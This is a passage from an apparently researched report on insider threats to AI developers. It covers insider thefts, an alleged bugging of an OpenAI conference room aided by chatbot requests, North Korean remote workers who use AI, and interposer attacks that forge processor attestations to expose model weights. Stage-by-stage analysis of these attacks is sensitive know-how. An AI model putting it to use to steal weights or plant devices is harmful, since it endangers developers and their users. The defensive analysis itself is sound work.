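O'Donoghue would have had far more trouble acting alone, because even with the transfer form filled in correctly, he would have had nowhere to send the £229 million. Rodley's group had prepared companies with names, addresses and websites but no real business, and had people ready to withdraw the money in several countries. An AI model could write the websites in minutes, but someone would still have to open the accounts and visit the banks.

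Model weights resemble the bank's money more than Coinbase's customer data. A cleaner who somehow copied them could not sell them openly, and the most likely buyers would be foreign governments or unscrupulous competitors. The cleaner would have to approach one, persuade it that the file was genuine, and trust it to pay. An AI model might suggest whom to contact, but the cleaner would again depend on a partner, who might be an undercover agent.

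An insider who is not after money does not need a buyer to delete a database or to embarrass a developer by publishing its secrets. The Akhters apparently had no buyer for the databases they destroyed, and the Discord group wanted to use Mythos Preview themselves. AI can most fully replace a skilled accomplice for people with motives like these.

The outsiders also supplied the idea. According to iTnews, people had heard O'Donoghue bragging in pubs about his position at the bank, and the gang recruited him specifically for this job. He had no known criminal history, so a criminal record check when the bank hired him would probably have found nothing. The Coinbase agents likewise responded to offers of cash. Some of these people might never have stolen anything if nobody had approached them, however good the technical advice they had. In the earlier calculation, a recruiter increases the share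 of people who are willing to steal, while an AI model mainly increases the share who know how.

This weakens the argument that AI will lead more insiders to act alone, but recruiters can use AI too, to find support agents online and write to thousands of them in their own languages. They also need fewer skilled members if a model can do the technical work. AI could therefore lead to more partnerships between insiders and criminals as well as more insiders who act alone.

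### Whether lone insiders are harder to catch

Every additional person in a plot can give it away. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a recruiter has to approach 20 support agents to find one who will sell data, and each has a 5% chance of telling their employer. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An insider who acts alone approaches nobody and receives no bribe that might appear in a bank account. A company that relies on its staff to report approaches would therefore lose much of its protection if insiders no longer needed recruiters.

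The two real cases suggest that the loss is smaller than this. Coinbase's letter to customers credits the detection to the company's monitoring of who opened customer records, which works equally well whether or not an agent has a partner. At Sumitomo Mitsui, staff came back after the weekend to find damaged computers and cut network cables. The published accounts of the two cases mention no worker who reported an offer and no bank that noticed a suspicious payment to the insider.

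The partners mattered more once the investigations had begun. O'Donoghue's phone records led the police to the two hackers, whose own phone records then helped to identify Rodley and Nash, according to The Register and iTnews. The camera footage was incriminating because it showed two strangers with O'Donoghue. If he had walked around the building alone at the weekend, he would have looked like a security supervisor doing his job. The police might then have known that someone had tampered with the computers without being able to prove who.

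An insider's questions to an AI model can also leave a trail, as Muneeb Akhter's did. A commercial chatbot's records may be better evidence than a phone bill, which shows that two people spoke but not what they said. An insider can avoid creating those records by running a downloaded model at home, although investigators may still find the conversations if they seize the computer.

### Small devices and the recorder at OpenAI

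Unlike a remote hacker, a guard or cleaner can leave a device behind in a room. RAND mentions one such device, a $180 cable that lets someone control a computer remotely. The insider would still need a partner or a capable AI model to get from that computer to anything valuable.

A hidden microphone is simpler, because a recording of a meeting can be valuable by itself. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on 30 September staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI believed it had been there about two days. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan put it there,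 although he had no authority to enter the room.

He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports, and faces up to five years in prison if convicted. Prosecutors have pointed to his frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. But his lawyer's bail request said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for the Saudi government. On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

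*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) lists requests sent between 24 and 30 September from a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife. The user asked for help building a continuous recorder, encrypting its memory card, listening to it live and making its USB connection carry only power. Prosecutors later identified the chatbot as ChatGPT and alleged that Alfozan was the one using it, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). They have not charged his wife. One of Alfozan's lawyers called the allegations out of character and said the defence would look into who was responsible.

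### Whether the recorder needed an engineer

Anyone can record a meeting without engineering skills by buying a voice recorder, hiding it and collecting it later. The device at OpenAI needed some programming. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card slot, of a kind that hobbyists buy and program. Power from the television would have let it run much longer than a small battery, and the power-only connection would have kept it from exchanging data with the television.

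If the prosecutors are right, the chatbot helped with that part. Only four days passed between the first of the listed requests and the approximate date of installation. It is hard to say how much uplift the chatbot provided, because a software engineer could have adapted published examples for such a board without AI, perhaps in a similar time. The same help would have mattered much more to a guard who had never programmed anything. Such a guard might not have known to make some of the requests, such as the one to "silence boot output", but a basic recorder would have worked without those features.

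Some of the device's features were more for escaping punishment than for recording. Encryption, for example, can stop investigators from finding out what the device recorded. OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files, and Gioino notes that nobody knows whether the device recorded a conversation at all. As with Muneeb Akhter's questions about clearing logs, the attempt at concealment achieved little, because the prosecutors had a great deal of other evidence.

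Being an engineer may even have been a disadvantage. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, and cameras recorded Alfozan near it on ten days in September, including for more than four hours on the day of the alleged installation. A cleaner who emptied the bins there every evening would have had a reason to enter, reach behind the television and come back for the memory card. If the allegations are true, someone in a less technical job could have carried out this attack with a chatbot's help, and would probably have attracted less attention. This case is therefore better evidence for the AI argument than the Opexus deletions, which depended on an administrator's account.

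Deciding where to put the device required different knowledge. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026), Alfozan allegedly asked one of the company's productivity tools between mid-August and mid-September about its meeting rooms and calendars, where its leaders met and where they usually saw outside partners. Gioino describes the tool as an AI agent internal to OpenAI. It could have given him knowledge of the company that a public chatbot does not have and that contractors and vendors' staff often lack.

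OpenAI could have prevented the recording with ordinary measures, such as a lock that opened only for people authorized to use the room, or a television with its USB ports disabled. It had no camera inside the room until after staff found the recorder. Frequent searches would limit how long a device could stay in place, whoever had hidden it. These precautions matter more for conference rooms and desks than for servers, because extracting data from protected server hardware takes much more than a hobbyist's circuit board.

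If the internal AI agent can read every calendar, a contractor with an account may be able to learn in a few minutes what a guard would learn only by watching the building for months. A developer can prevent this by having the agent check what each person is allowed to see before answering, as the company's other systems should already do. The agent could also send an alert when someone repeatedly asks about rooms they cannot book, although many of those questions would come from new employees trying to find a meeting. OpenAI had not told Fortune whether it noticed Alfozan's alleged questions before it found the recorder.

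## North Korean remote workers who use AI to hold technical jobs

The Coinbase agents and the guard at Sumitomo Mitsui already had their jobs when criminals recruited them. North Korea instead gets its own people hired as remote workers at foreign companies, mainly to earn wages for the state. Many of them use AI to pass interviews and do the work, so AI helps them gain and keep access before any attack.

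### From a borrowed name to a company laptop

The worker first needs somebody else's identity. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen American identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme That Generated Income*. Other people rent out their own identities. The worker then applies for remote jobs and freelance contracts, and can pay a stand-in to attend the interview. Paid helpers also take drug tests and give fingerprints, according to the FBI's public notice *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026).

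The employer mails a laptop to the worker's supposed home. A helper there keeps it switched on and connected, and the worker controls it from abroad with remote desktop software or through a small device that relays the screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet. The employer sees a connection from an ordinary American house. Investigators call a house with many such laptops a laptop farm. The FBI has seen teams move to more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that losing one does less damage.

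Helpers also receive the wages and pass them on. The North Korean government takes an estimated 85% to 90% of the revenue. Many workers do the job they are paid for, but the employer's data still leaves because most of them must record their screens to show managers outside the company what they did that day. They record on their own computers, where the employer's monitoring cannot detect it. Some also steal data deliberately and threaten to publish it unless the company pays.

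The FBI puts the number of workers in the thousands. *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, cites a March 2026 US Treasury statement that the schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024. That equals about 6,000 annual salaries of $130,000.

Individual cases suggest that most jobs don't last long. Christina Chapman of Arizona helped workers earn more than $17 million from over 300 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*. Otto (2026), *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, reports that US authorities announced charges against 14 people in October 2026. Two of them, both Americans, allegedly helped workers earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026, according to Greig (2026),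 *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*. These earnings average about $57,000 and $43,000 per company, or four to five months' pay at $130,000 a year, although some jobs may have been part-time or badly paid and so lasted longer. In September, federal officers had raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

### What Anthropic saw and what it inferred

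The claim that AI supplies the skill these workers lack comes mainly from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). Anthropic had banned many accounts that North Korean operatives were using, and it sorted their requests by type.

| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Building the visible parts of websites and apps | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Preparing for interviews | 10% |
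| Server-side programming | 3% |

About 80% of the workers' AI use was consistent with already having a job. Anthropic illustrated the requests with examples it labelled as simulated, in which users ask how to use Outlook, what a database address means and how to interpret a smiley in a message.

Anthropic concluded that the operatives could not write code, fix bugs or communicate professionally without Claude. But it could see only what they typed into Claude, so it could not directly observe how they worked without it. A competent programmer might also ask a model to write a settings page to save time. The questions about Outlook are better evidence, since few people with experience of office work would need to ask them, but Anthropic did not publish how common they were.

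Anthropic had less direct evidence for some of its other claims. A web summary, Anthropic (2025), presents the operatives' jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies as Anthropic's own discovery, but the full report attributes this to public reporting. Anthropic also argued that AI had removed a bottleneck, because North Korea could previously deploy only as many workers as it could train over several years at its universities. This is plausible, but Anthropic had no count of workers before and after they began using AI.

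Other evidence from 2025 supports the narrower claim that the workers used AI at every stage of getting hired. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) describes services that write and criticise CVs, conduct practice interviews by webcam, and test whether an application will pass an employer's automated screening. The FBI warned in a January 2025 notice of applicants who changed their faces with AI during video interviews. In a second notice that July, it reported that American helpers were buying access to AI models for the workers.

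### What sources found in 2026

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published in October, covers several North Korean groups, including Jasper Sleet, Microsoft's name for a group that runs remote workers. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), a summary of the findings, reports that Microsoft placed Jasper Sleet in the highest of four stages of AI adoption, where a group uses AI throughout its work. Microsoft also judged that people still direct these operations. Its most concrete evidence concerns a different group and activity. Microsoft found more than 100 files made to deceive particular targets, with metadata showing that the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes. It inferred from the speed that an AI platform had very probably written them.

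Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from November, is less relevant to remote workers. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Google described Chinese and North Korean hackers who used AI to analyse stolen information, spread through networks and impersonate recruiters. Unlike the remote workers, who deceive employers, fake recruiters target job seekers.

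*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a cell of North Korean workers that relied on AI in interviews and on a laptop farm in the United States. The researcher Hayden McKenzie got into another cell's Slack channels and watched a new recruit, called Jasmine, for three weeks. Jasmine had no technical skills and had never been interviewed for a job. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the cell gave her a false identity and put her in front of a client's chief executive within days.

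The cell recruited Jasmine because it wanted someone with good spoken English to attend interviews and meetings, not to program. Other members, already under contract to the same client, did the technical work, so her case does not clearly confirm what Anthropic found, although it seems to at first. An employer who met Jasmine and later received good code could not have told whether a colleague or an AI model had written it.

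Governments also describe the workforce as more skilled than Anthropic does. In July 2026 several of them warned jointly, in the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), that the workers often have high-level IT skills. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the governments were describing the whole workforce, while Anthropic could see only workers who used Claude, and those who relied on it most may have been less skilled than the rest.

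Freelancers can also substitute for skill. Workers increasingly pay freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the assignments, according to the FBI's October notice. An AI model costs much less, answers at once and can't report the fraud to the employer over low pay. AI therefore seems to make the scheme cheaper and easier to expand, but the scheme probably doesn't depend on it. Chapman's $17 million and the Treasury's figure for 2024 both support this, because the workers earned much of that money before AI models could do a programmer's job reliably.

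### Why skill tests no longer keep these workers out

In the earlier calculation, AI increased the share of contractors who know how to do harm, but here it increases the number of insiders willing to do it. If one in a thousand of a developer's 2,000 contractors is willing, the developer has two such people. If it also hires one North Korean worker, it has three, a 50% increase.

A worker who relies on Claude to build a web page probably could not find and copy a set of model weights. But the worker reports to a state that has skilled hackers and can lend them a working account, much as O'Donoghue let two strangers into the bank. The harm depends more on the worker's orders than on the worker's ability. The usual order is apparently to keep earning a salary, which a worker who steals something conspicuous risks losing.

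Interviews and coding tests made fraud harder, even though employers never designed them to detect dishonesty. An impostor had to be good at the job or find someone who was. That requirement is now much easier to meet in remote work, because a model can suggest answers during the interview, complete the coding test and then do the assignments. Even months of satisfactory work are therefore little evidence of who is doing it. Questioning candidates in person would remove most of this help, but it would also exclude skilled and honest people who cannot travel.

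AI may have only partly weakened skill tests as a safeguard. If the governments are right about the workers' abilities, many would have passed without AI. The tests could screen out only the less able workers, and nobody has published an estimate of how many there were.

Skill tests are even less help for jobs that need little technical skill. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (August 2026) reported on five suspected workers in IT, sales and marketing, and healthcare whom the security company Huntress had investigated that year. An employer would not give a salesperson a coding test. Fluent English might once have been a fair sign that a candidate was who they claimed to be, but AI can easily supply it in writing.

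Huntress found the five through their identity documents and working hours. Two people at one company had submitted photographs of what was clearly the same Chinese identity card, with identical damage on the back. In a healthcare case, fewer than half of the actions on each of three accounts fell within expected business hours, and activity peaked at 9 a.m. Pyongyang time. This evidence did not depend on how well anyone did the job. But a more careful team could avoid both mistakes, and many honest remote workers also keep odd hours.

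### The defence worker who lent his clearance

On 28 October 2026, John Allen Kurrle Jr., a 62-year-old from Gainesville, Virginia, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He held a top-secret security clearance and had worked for a US defence contractor from June to August 2025, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026). He let other people use his name and clearance to apply for remote jobs, and kept the laptops that employers sent to his house. He also admitted using another person's identity without consent. He does not dispute that North Korea probably benefited, but says he did not know of the connection at the time.

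The group sent at least 88 applications, many of them for sensitive work with government contractors. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, reports that these led to nine job offers between June and October 2025, with salaries from $120,000 to $190,000. The longest and best paid job lasted about three weeks and brought in $4,800, so the whole scheme cannot have earned more than about $41,000. The nine jobs would have paid more than $1 million if held for a year.

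Only one of the jobs has a publicly known reason for failing. A company in Ventura, California, hired "Kurrle" as a software engineer for a generative AI project for part of the US military. During a video call to confirm the new employee's right to work in the United States, the company noticed that the person on screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. It dismissed the impostor before any work on the military contract had begun. By then it had sent a laptop and paid almost $2,200 for 32 hours of onboarding. Onboarding can teach a newcomer a good deal about a company's systems, though nobody has reported that the impostor took anything.

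Whoever applied for the Ventura job had evidently satisfied the company about their technical ability. A look at the person's face exposed the fraud, which the hiring process had missed. The impostor was easy to spot because the team had chosen the identity of Kurrle, who was 62. The team might have escaped notice if the impostor had been closer to Kurrle's age or if Kurrle had taken the call himself.

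An older case shows how well the second method can work. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland lied about his education and experience to get remote programming jobs in his own name, as part of a scheme to get work at US companies and government agencies for people based in China. The scheme lasted several years, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. Comparing Vong's face with his documents would not have exposed him, because he was the person named on them.

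Vetting failed differently here than at Opexus. A longer background check would have found the Akhters' convictions. A check on Kurrle would have examined him and not the person working under his name. His clearance would have made the application look safer than most, although it showed only that investigators had once found Kurrle himself trustworthy. His case was not an isolated one, since Greig reports that the FBI has warned that North Korean workers are looking for identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring clearances.

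### Attempts on AI developers and their suppliers

There is no known public case of a North Korean worker getting a job at one of the leading AI developers or at a firm that supplies them with staff or data. The closest example in the Kurrle case is the company in Ventura, whose customer was the military.

Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey pleaded guilty to taking part in a scheme that placed workers at several Fortune 500 companies and a defence contractor, according to the Justice Department's *New Jersey Man Pleads Guilty to Participating in Scheme to Generate Revenue*. Prosecutors had described the contractor as a Californian developer of AI-powered equipment, and alleged that someone overseas took export-controlled technical data from it in early 2024. The alleged theft was from a company that builds AI products, but not one that trains the most advanced models.

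The lack of a known case at a leading developer is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Prosecutors rarely name the companies that hired these workers, and the companies have little reason to disclose it themselves. Kapko writes that the scheme has reached hundreds of Fortune 500 companies. AI developers pay very well and employ many programmers, so they would attract a team that wanted only wages. But people who work near model weights often work in an office, where a borrowed name and a laptop at a U.S. address are of little use.

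Suppliers look more exposed. Mercor hired Katya, the annotator described earlier, after an AI interviewed her over a webcam, and she worked from her own computer. A team that practises interviews and uses a borrowed identity is well prepared for such a process. Mercor's background check would have examined the borrowed name, as an employer's check on Kurrle would have. Its monitoring software might have detected remote control of the computer if the team relayed the screen with software rather than a separate device.

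Early dismissal would also protect an annotation firm less than it protected Kurrle's employers. An engineer has little time in three weeks to learn a company's systems and find something worth stealing, but an annotator needs the project's instructions to begin work, so an impostor could copy them on the first day.

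## Data-centre technicians and attacks on protected chips

Unlike remote workers, data-centre technicians open servers as part of their job, and some of those servers hold model weights. Encryption built into the processor is meant to keep the data secret even from people with physical access to the machine. In autumn 2025, academic researchers broke that protection on current server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Whether this makes technicians a serious threat depends on how much of the remaining work they could do with advice from an AI model.

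### Who works in a data centre

Most people in a data centre do not work for the AI developer whose models run there, and many do not work for the operator either.

| Group | Usual employer | Reason for being there | Contact with servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's technicians | Data-centre operator | Cabling, power and failed parts | Often open them |
| Clients' engineers | AI developer or cloud company | Maintaining their own equipment | Open their own company's |
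| Field engineers | Hardware manufacturer or its subcontractor | Repairs under warranty | Open the faulty machine |
| Maintenance contractors | Outside firms | Cooling, electrical and fire systems | Work near them |
| Guards and cleaners | Outside firms | Security and cleaning | Work near them |

The attacks below all require someone to open a server and reach its memory. Technicians, unlike cleaners, would not look out of place doing this.

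NPSA advises operators to apply the same personnel security measures to contractors as to their own employees, and says contractors may be a greater risk. Companies often recruit them in a hurry and feel pressure to skip checks, especially for short jobs. A contractor's income may be irregular, and some work for competing organisations at the same time. A contractor whose contract is repeatedly renewed can also stay on site for years with little or no new screening. These risks concern loyalty and money, so they exist whether or not the contractor can use AI.

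An AI developer that rents space or computers does not choose the technicians who service the hardware. NPSA's *People risks for users* (2023) tells customers to seek assurance that the data-centre operator screens anyone who may gain access to their critical assets. That assurance may not cover a field engineer whom the server's manufacturer sends through a subcontractor.

A technician can do serious damage without attacking a chip. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists damage to network equipment, theft of intellectual property and sabotage among the harms an insider with physical access could cause. It cites a survey in which 61% of professionals called physical security a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024. The survey measures concern, not attacks. Cutting a cable takes no technical advice, so AI adds little to that danger.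 AI could add more to the danger of someone stealing weights from a protected machine, which used to take rare expertise.

### What confidential computing promises

Encryption can protect data on a drive or on its way across a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by having the processor encrypt part of the computer's memory and stop other software, including the machine owner's operating system, from reading it. Engineers call the protected area a secure enclave or trusted execution environment. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect entire virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out.

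In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that a cloud company runs the enclave's chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. As long as the manufacturer's protections work, the customer no longer has to trust the cloud company to keep the data secret.

The customer also needs to know that the protections are switched on. To show this, the processor produces an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software is running, and the manufacturer vouches for the signature. An AI developer can keep its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine with a satisfactory attestation. This arrangement depends on the signing key staying secret, because someone who extracts it can sign a false attestation for a machine with no protection.

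During use, model weights sit mostly in the memory of specialised AI chips, not in the main memory that Intel and AMD processors encrypt. But according to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the neighbouring general-purpose processor's protections to isolate their memory and verify their code. A weakness in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore undermine the protection of weights on an Nvidia chip.

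### What the 2025 attacks recovered

Three attacks became public within a month. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and its slot.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 (older) | DDR4 (older) | DDR5 (current) |
| Protections broken | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
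| Intel processors affected | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers obtained | Protected data | A key for signing attestations | Keys for signing attestations, and other secret keys |

The main weakness is that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, so an observer can learn something by watching for repetition. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers used a stronger method that avoided this problem. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that server processors dropped that method to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

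The same team wanted to learn whether low-budget hobbyists could mount such an attack. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but the team built its own from secondhand parts for less than $1,000. They used it to extract a signing key from a machine with Intel's highest trust rating. They also recovered secret keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers.

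In the demonstration most relevant to AI developers, the team presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run work on an unprotected machine that appeared to be protected. One of the applications they compromised this way was an interface to a language model. A developer that relied on attestation alone could be tricked into sending its weights to a machine where somebody else could read them, although the attack does not read weights out of an Nvidia chip's memory.

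These attacks required control of the server's software as well as physical access to its memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) describes the Battering RAM attacker as having both privileged access and access to the motherboard. The TEE.fail team modified the kernel, the core of the operating system. A technician who is allowed only to handle the memory would therefore also need to gain control of the software.

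Estimates of how long these attacks take differ. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. Schneier describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The two TEE.fail estimates may cover different steps, and neither appears to include preparation or practice.

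The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, by these methods or any other, as of December 2025. Most of the services the researchers attacked belonged to the blockchain industry, and some were test versions.

### Why the manufacturers will not repair the flaw

Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that the research does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation, and the company had already taken that position on Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

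Schneier objects that physical access is the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. The disagreement comes partly from how people describe the technology. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the Battering RAM work took place, describes confidential computing as a shield against even the cloud provider. The manufacturers promise less in their technical documents, because they assume the data centre will keep attackers away from the hardware.

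*C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads, states this assumption more clearly than most. It trusts whoever racks and cables the machine not to attack the chips physically. In a cloud deployment, that is usually the same company whose software administrators the design does not trust. The customer is therefore protected against an administrator at a keyboard but relies on the company's technicians being honest or well supervised.

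Manufacturers sometimes repair flaws outside their stated scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that required physical access, for which the company released mitigations in December 2025 as an extra precaution. AMD could address that flaw by updating firmware, the low-level software built into a machine, whereas replacing a processor's memory encryption requires designing a new processor.

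Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) concluded that waiting for a robust hardware fix was still unrealistic. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a more radical solution, the secure weight module. The module, still only a proposal, would be a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computation inside itself, with no general-purpose software and only a narrow connection to the outside. Thiergart and colleagues also want tamper protection around the parts of AI chips that handle unencrypted data, but warn that this takes years to develop and that customers have to ask for it while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

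### How location checks change the value of an insider

An attacker who can forge attestations may not need to enter a data centre. The attacker can buy a server with a genuine Intel processor, extract its key at home and pretend that the machine is protected. If an AI developer accepts an attestation from any genuine processor, a technician's access gives this attacker no advantage.

The usual response is to check where the machine is. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that runs a data centre records the unique identifier of each processor and signs a certificate for it. A customer then accepts an attestation only if it comes from a processor on the organisation's list. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar system for its own processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and Sakurai reports that Intel now ships it with its attestation software. These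 schemes exclude a server in the attacker's home, provided the operator's own machines are secure.

Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the operator's machines and leaves the operator responsible for preventing that access. Location checks therefore protect well against outsiders but hardly at all against technicians. They also make a dishonest technician more valuable to an outsider, who can no longer use their own server and needs someone with physical access to an approved one.

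Guards do little to stop an attack by a technician, who has permission to pass them and a reason to be beside an open server with tools. In a review, the Ritual engineer argues that a physical attack would be conspicuous at large cloud companies, which have armed guards, biometric locks and continuous surveillance. The attacker would have to get the equipment past the guards, install it on a running system and recover the data, and other people would probably find out. This is a good argument about strangers, but it is weaker for technicians. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and names data-centre maintenance staff as a way to get the access it requires. Both descriptions may be right, since people could see an attack that leaves nothing in a computer's records.

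Some attackers may not need a technician even to attack an approved machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting a fundamental secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP in which the attacker controls the firmware that starts the machine. A cloud company's system administrators are better placed than its technicians to use methods like these.

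### Inventing, building and using the equipment

At least against memory encryption, university teams have now cheaply carried out attacks that RAND in 2024 expected only from large organisations. But those teams are experts, and their success does not show that a technician could do the same. No published study appears to have tested whether a technician with an AI model could carry out one of these attacks, so the judgements in the table below rest on analysis rather than test results.

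| Stage | What it requires | What AI advice could add |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the attack | Research expertise in processors and cryptography | Little, since researchers have published the idea |
| Building the equipment | Electronics skills, parts and repeated testing | A good deal, but not manual practice |
| Fitting it to a server | Permission to open the machine and enough time | Almost nothing |
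| Controlling the server's software | An administrator's account or similar access | Help with writing software, but not the account |
| Using the recovered secrets | Knowledge of the developer's systems and a connection to them | Some general help |

Inventing the attack was the hardest intellectual step, and nobody has to repeat it for the processors already in use. A technician who could not follow the research papers might understand a chatbot's explanation of them. That is a real gain in knowledge, but building a working device takes much more. If manufacturers eventually change their encryption, an attacker would again need new research, and AI might then matter more in inventing the attack.

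AI advice could help most with building the equipment. A model could explain unfamiliar terms, suggest why a test failed and help interpret the results. The specialists who claim that hobbyists could do this built the equipment themselves, and they did not report having hobbyists try it. Current memory also works at very high speed, so a small mistake can stop the machine from starting. Even Sohaib Akhter, a trained engineer, broke the device he was hiding at the State Department. A model can point out a connection that looks wrong, but the person still needs practice to develop a steady hand.

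A technician could skip this stage by getting a finished device from someone else. Schneier's argument about the gap between skill and ability applies most strongly here, because people could use a packaged device without understanding it. But the technician would then depend on a supplier as well as, or instead of, an AI model. The supplier could be a criminal group or a foreign state, which would probably also provide instructions.

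Technicians could already fit the device better than most hackers, since they replace memory modules as part of their job. A few minutes with the right machine could be enough. They need permission and time alone from their employer, and an escort or a second technician takes away much of both. The operator can also inspect a server after any unplanned shutdown before returning it to service.

Controlling the software is likely to be the biggest obstacle. A technician who replaces parts usually doesn't need an administrator's account on the same server. An AI model could help write the necessary changes to the operating system, but to install them the technician would have to find an administrator willing to help, steal an account or exploit another flaw. A field engineer who both repairs and administers a machine is more dangerous, with or without AI.

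Even a successful extraction might yield only a key. To obtain the weights with it, the technician would have to know how the developer's systems release them and get those systems to send them to the wrong place. AI can explain how such systems generally work, but the details are private, and a technician who works for a different company may never have seen them. A limit on large data transfers could stop the weights from leaving the building, but it would not stop the key, which is tiny.

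An invented example shows how much separating hardware access from software access could matter. Suppose 500 people can open a company's servers, one in a thousand is willing to attack them, and AI raises the share who could use the equipment from 2% to 20%.

| | Share who also control the software | Expected capable insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50% | 0.005 |
| With AI | 50% | 0.05 |
| With AI, after separating the roles | 2% | 0.002 |

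In the last case, the risk is lower than it was before AI, even though ten times as many technicians know what to do. The calculation does not include the risk of a technician and an administrator working together. Separating their roles would not prevent that, though it would force a lone insider to find a partner.

### Parts that arrive by post or return from repair

Some workers at factories, distributors, server assemblers and repair workshops handle a server's parts without entering the data centre. They may have a part for days, with no guard from another company nearby, which gives them far more time than a technician has during a repair.

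They usually know much less about where the part will end up. Someone at a memory factory may not know which customer will receive a particular module, let alone whether it will go into a machine that handles weights. An AI model cannot supply that information either. A vendor's employee who prepares a named developer's order has a much better opportunity.

SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM interposer can stay in place unnoticed, so someone could conceivably fit one before a server is delivered. The TEE.fail equipment would be much harder to disguise as an ordinary part because it included a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument that records electrical signals. With either device, someone would still have to control the server's software after installation. A lone employee at a supplier would struggle to do this, but a state could place one person at the supplier and another at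 the cloud company.

Repair is a weaker point because it can give one person both kinds of access. A workshop may start a faulty server with its own diagnostic software, so the same person controls the software and can reach the memory. The weights should no longer be in the machine, but its processor still contains the secrets it uses to produce attestations. If somebody extracts those secrets during the repair, a developer could trust a false attestation after the server returns to service.

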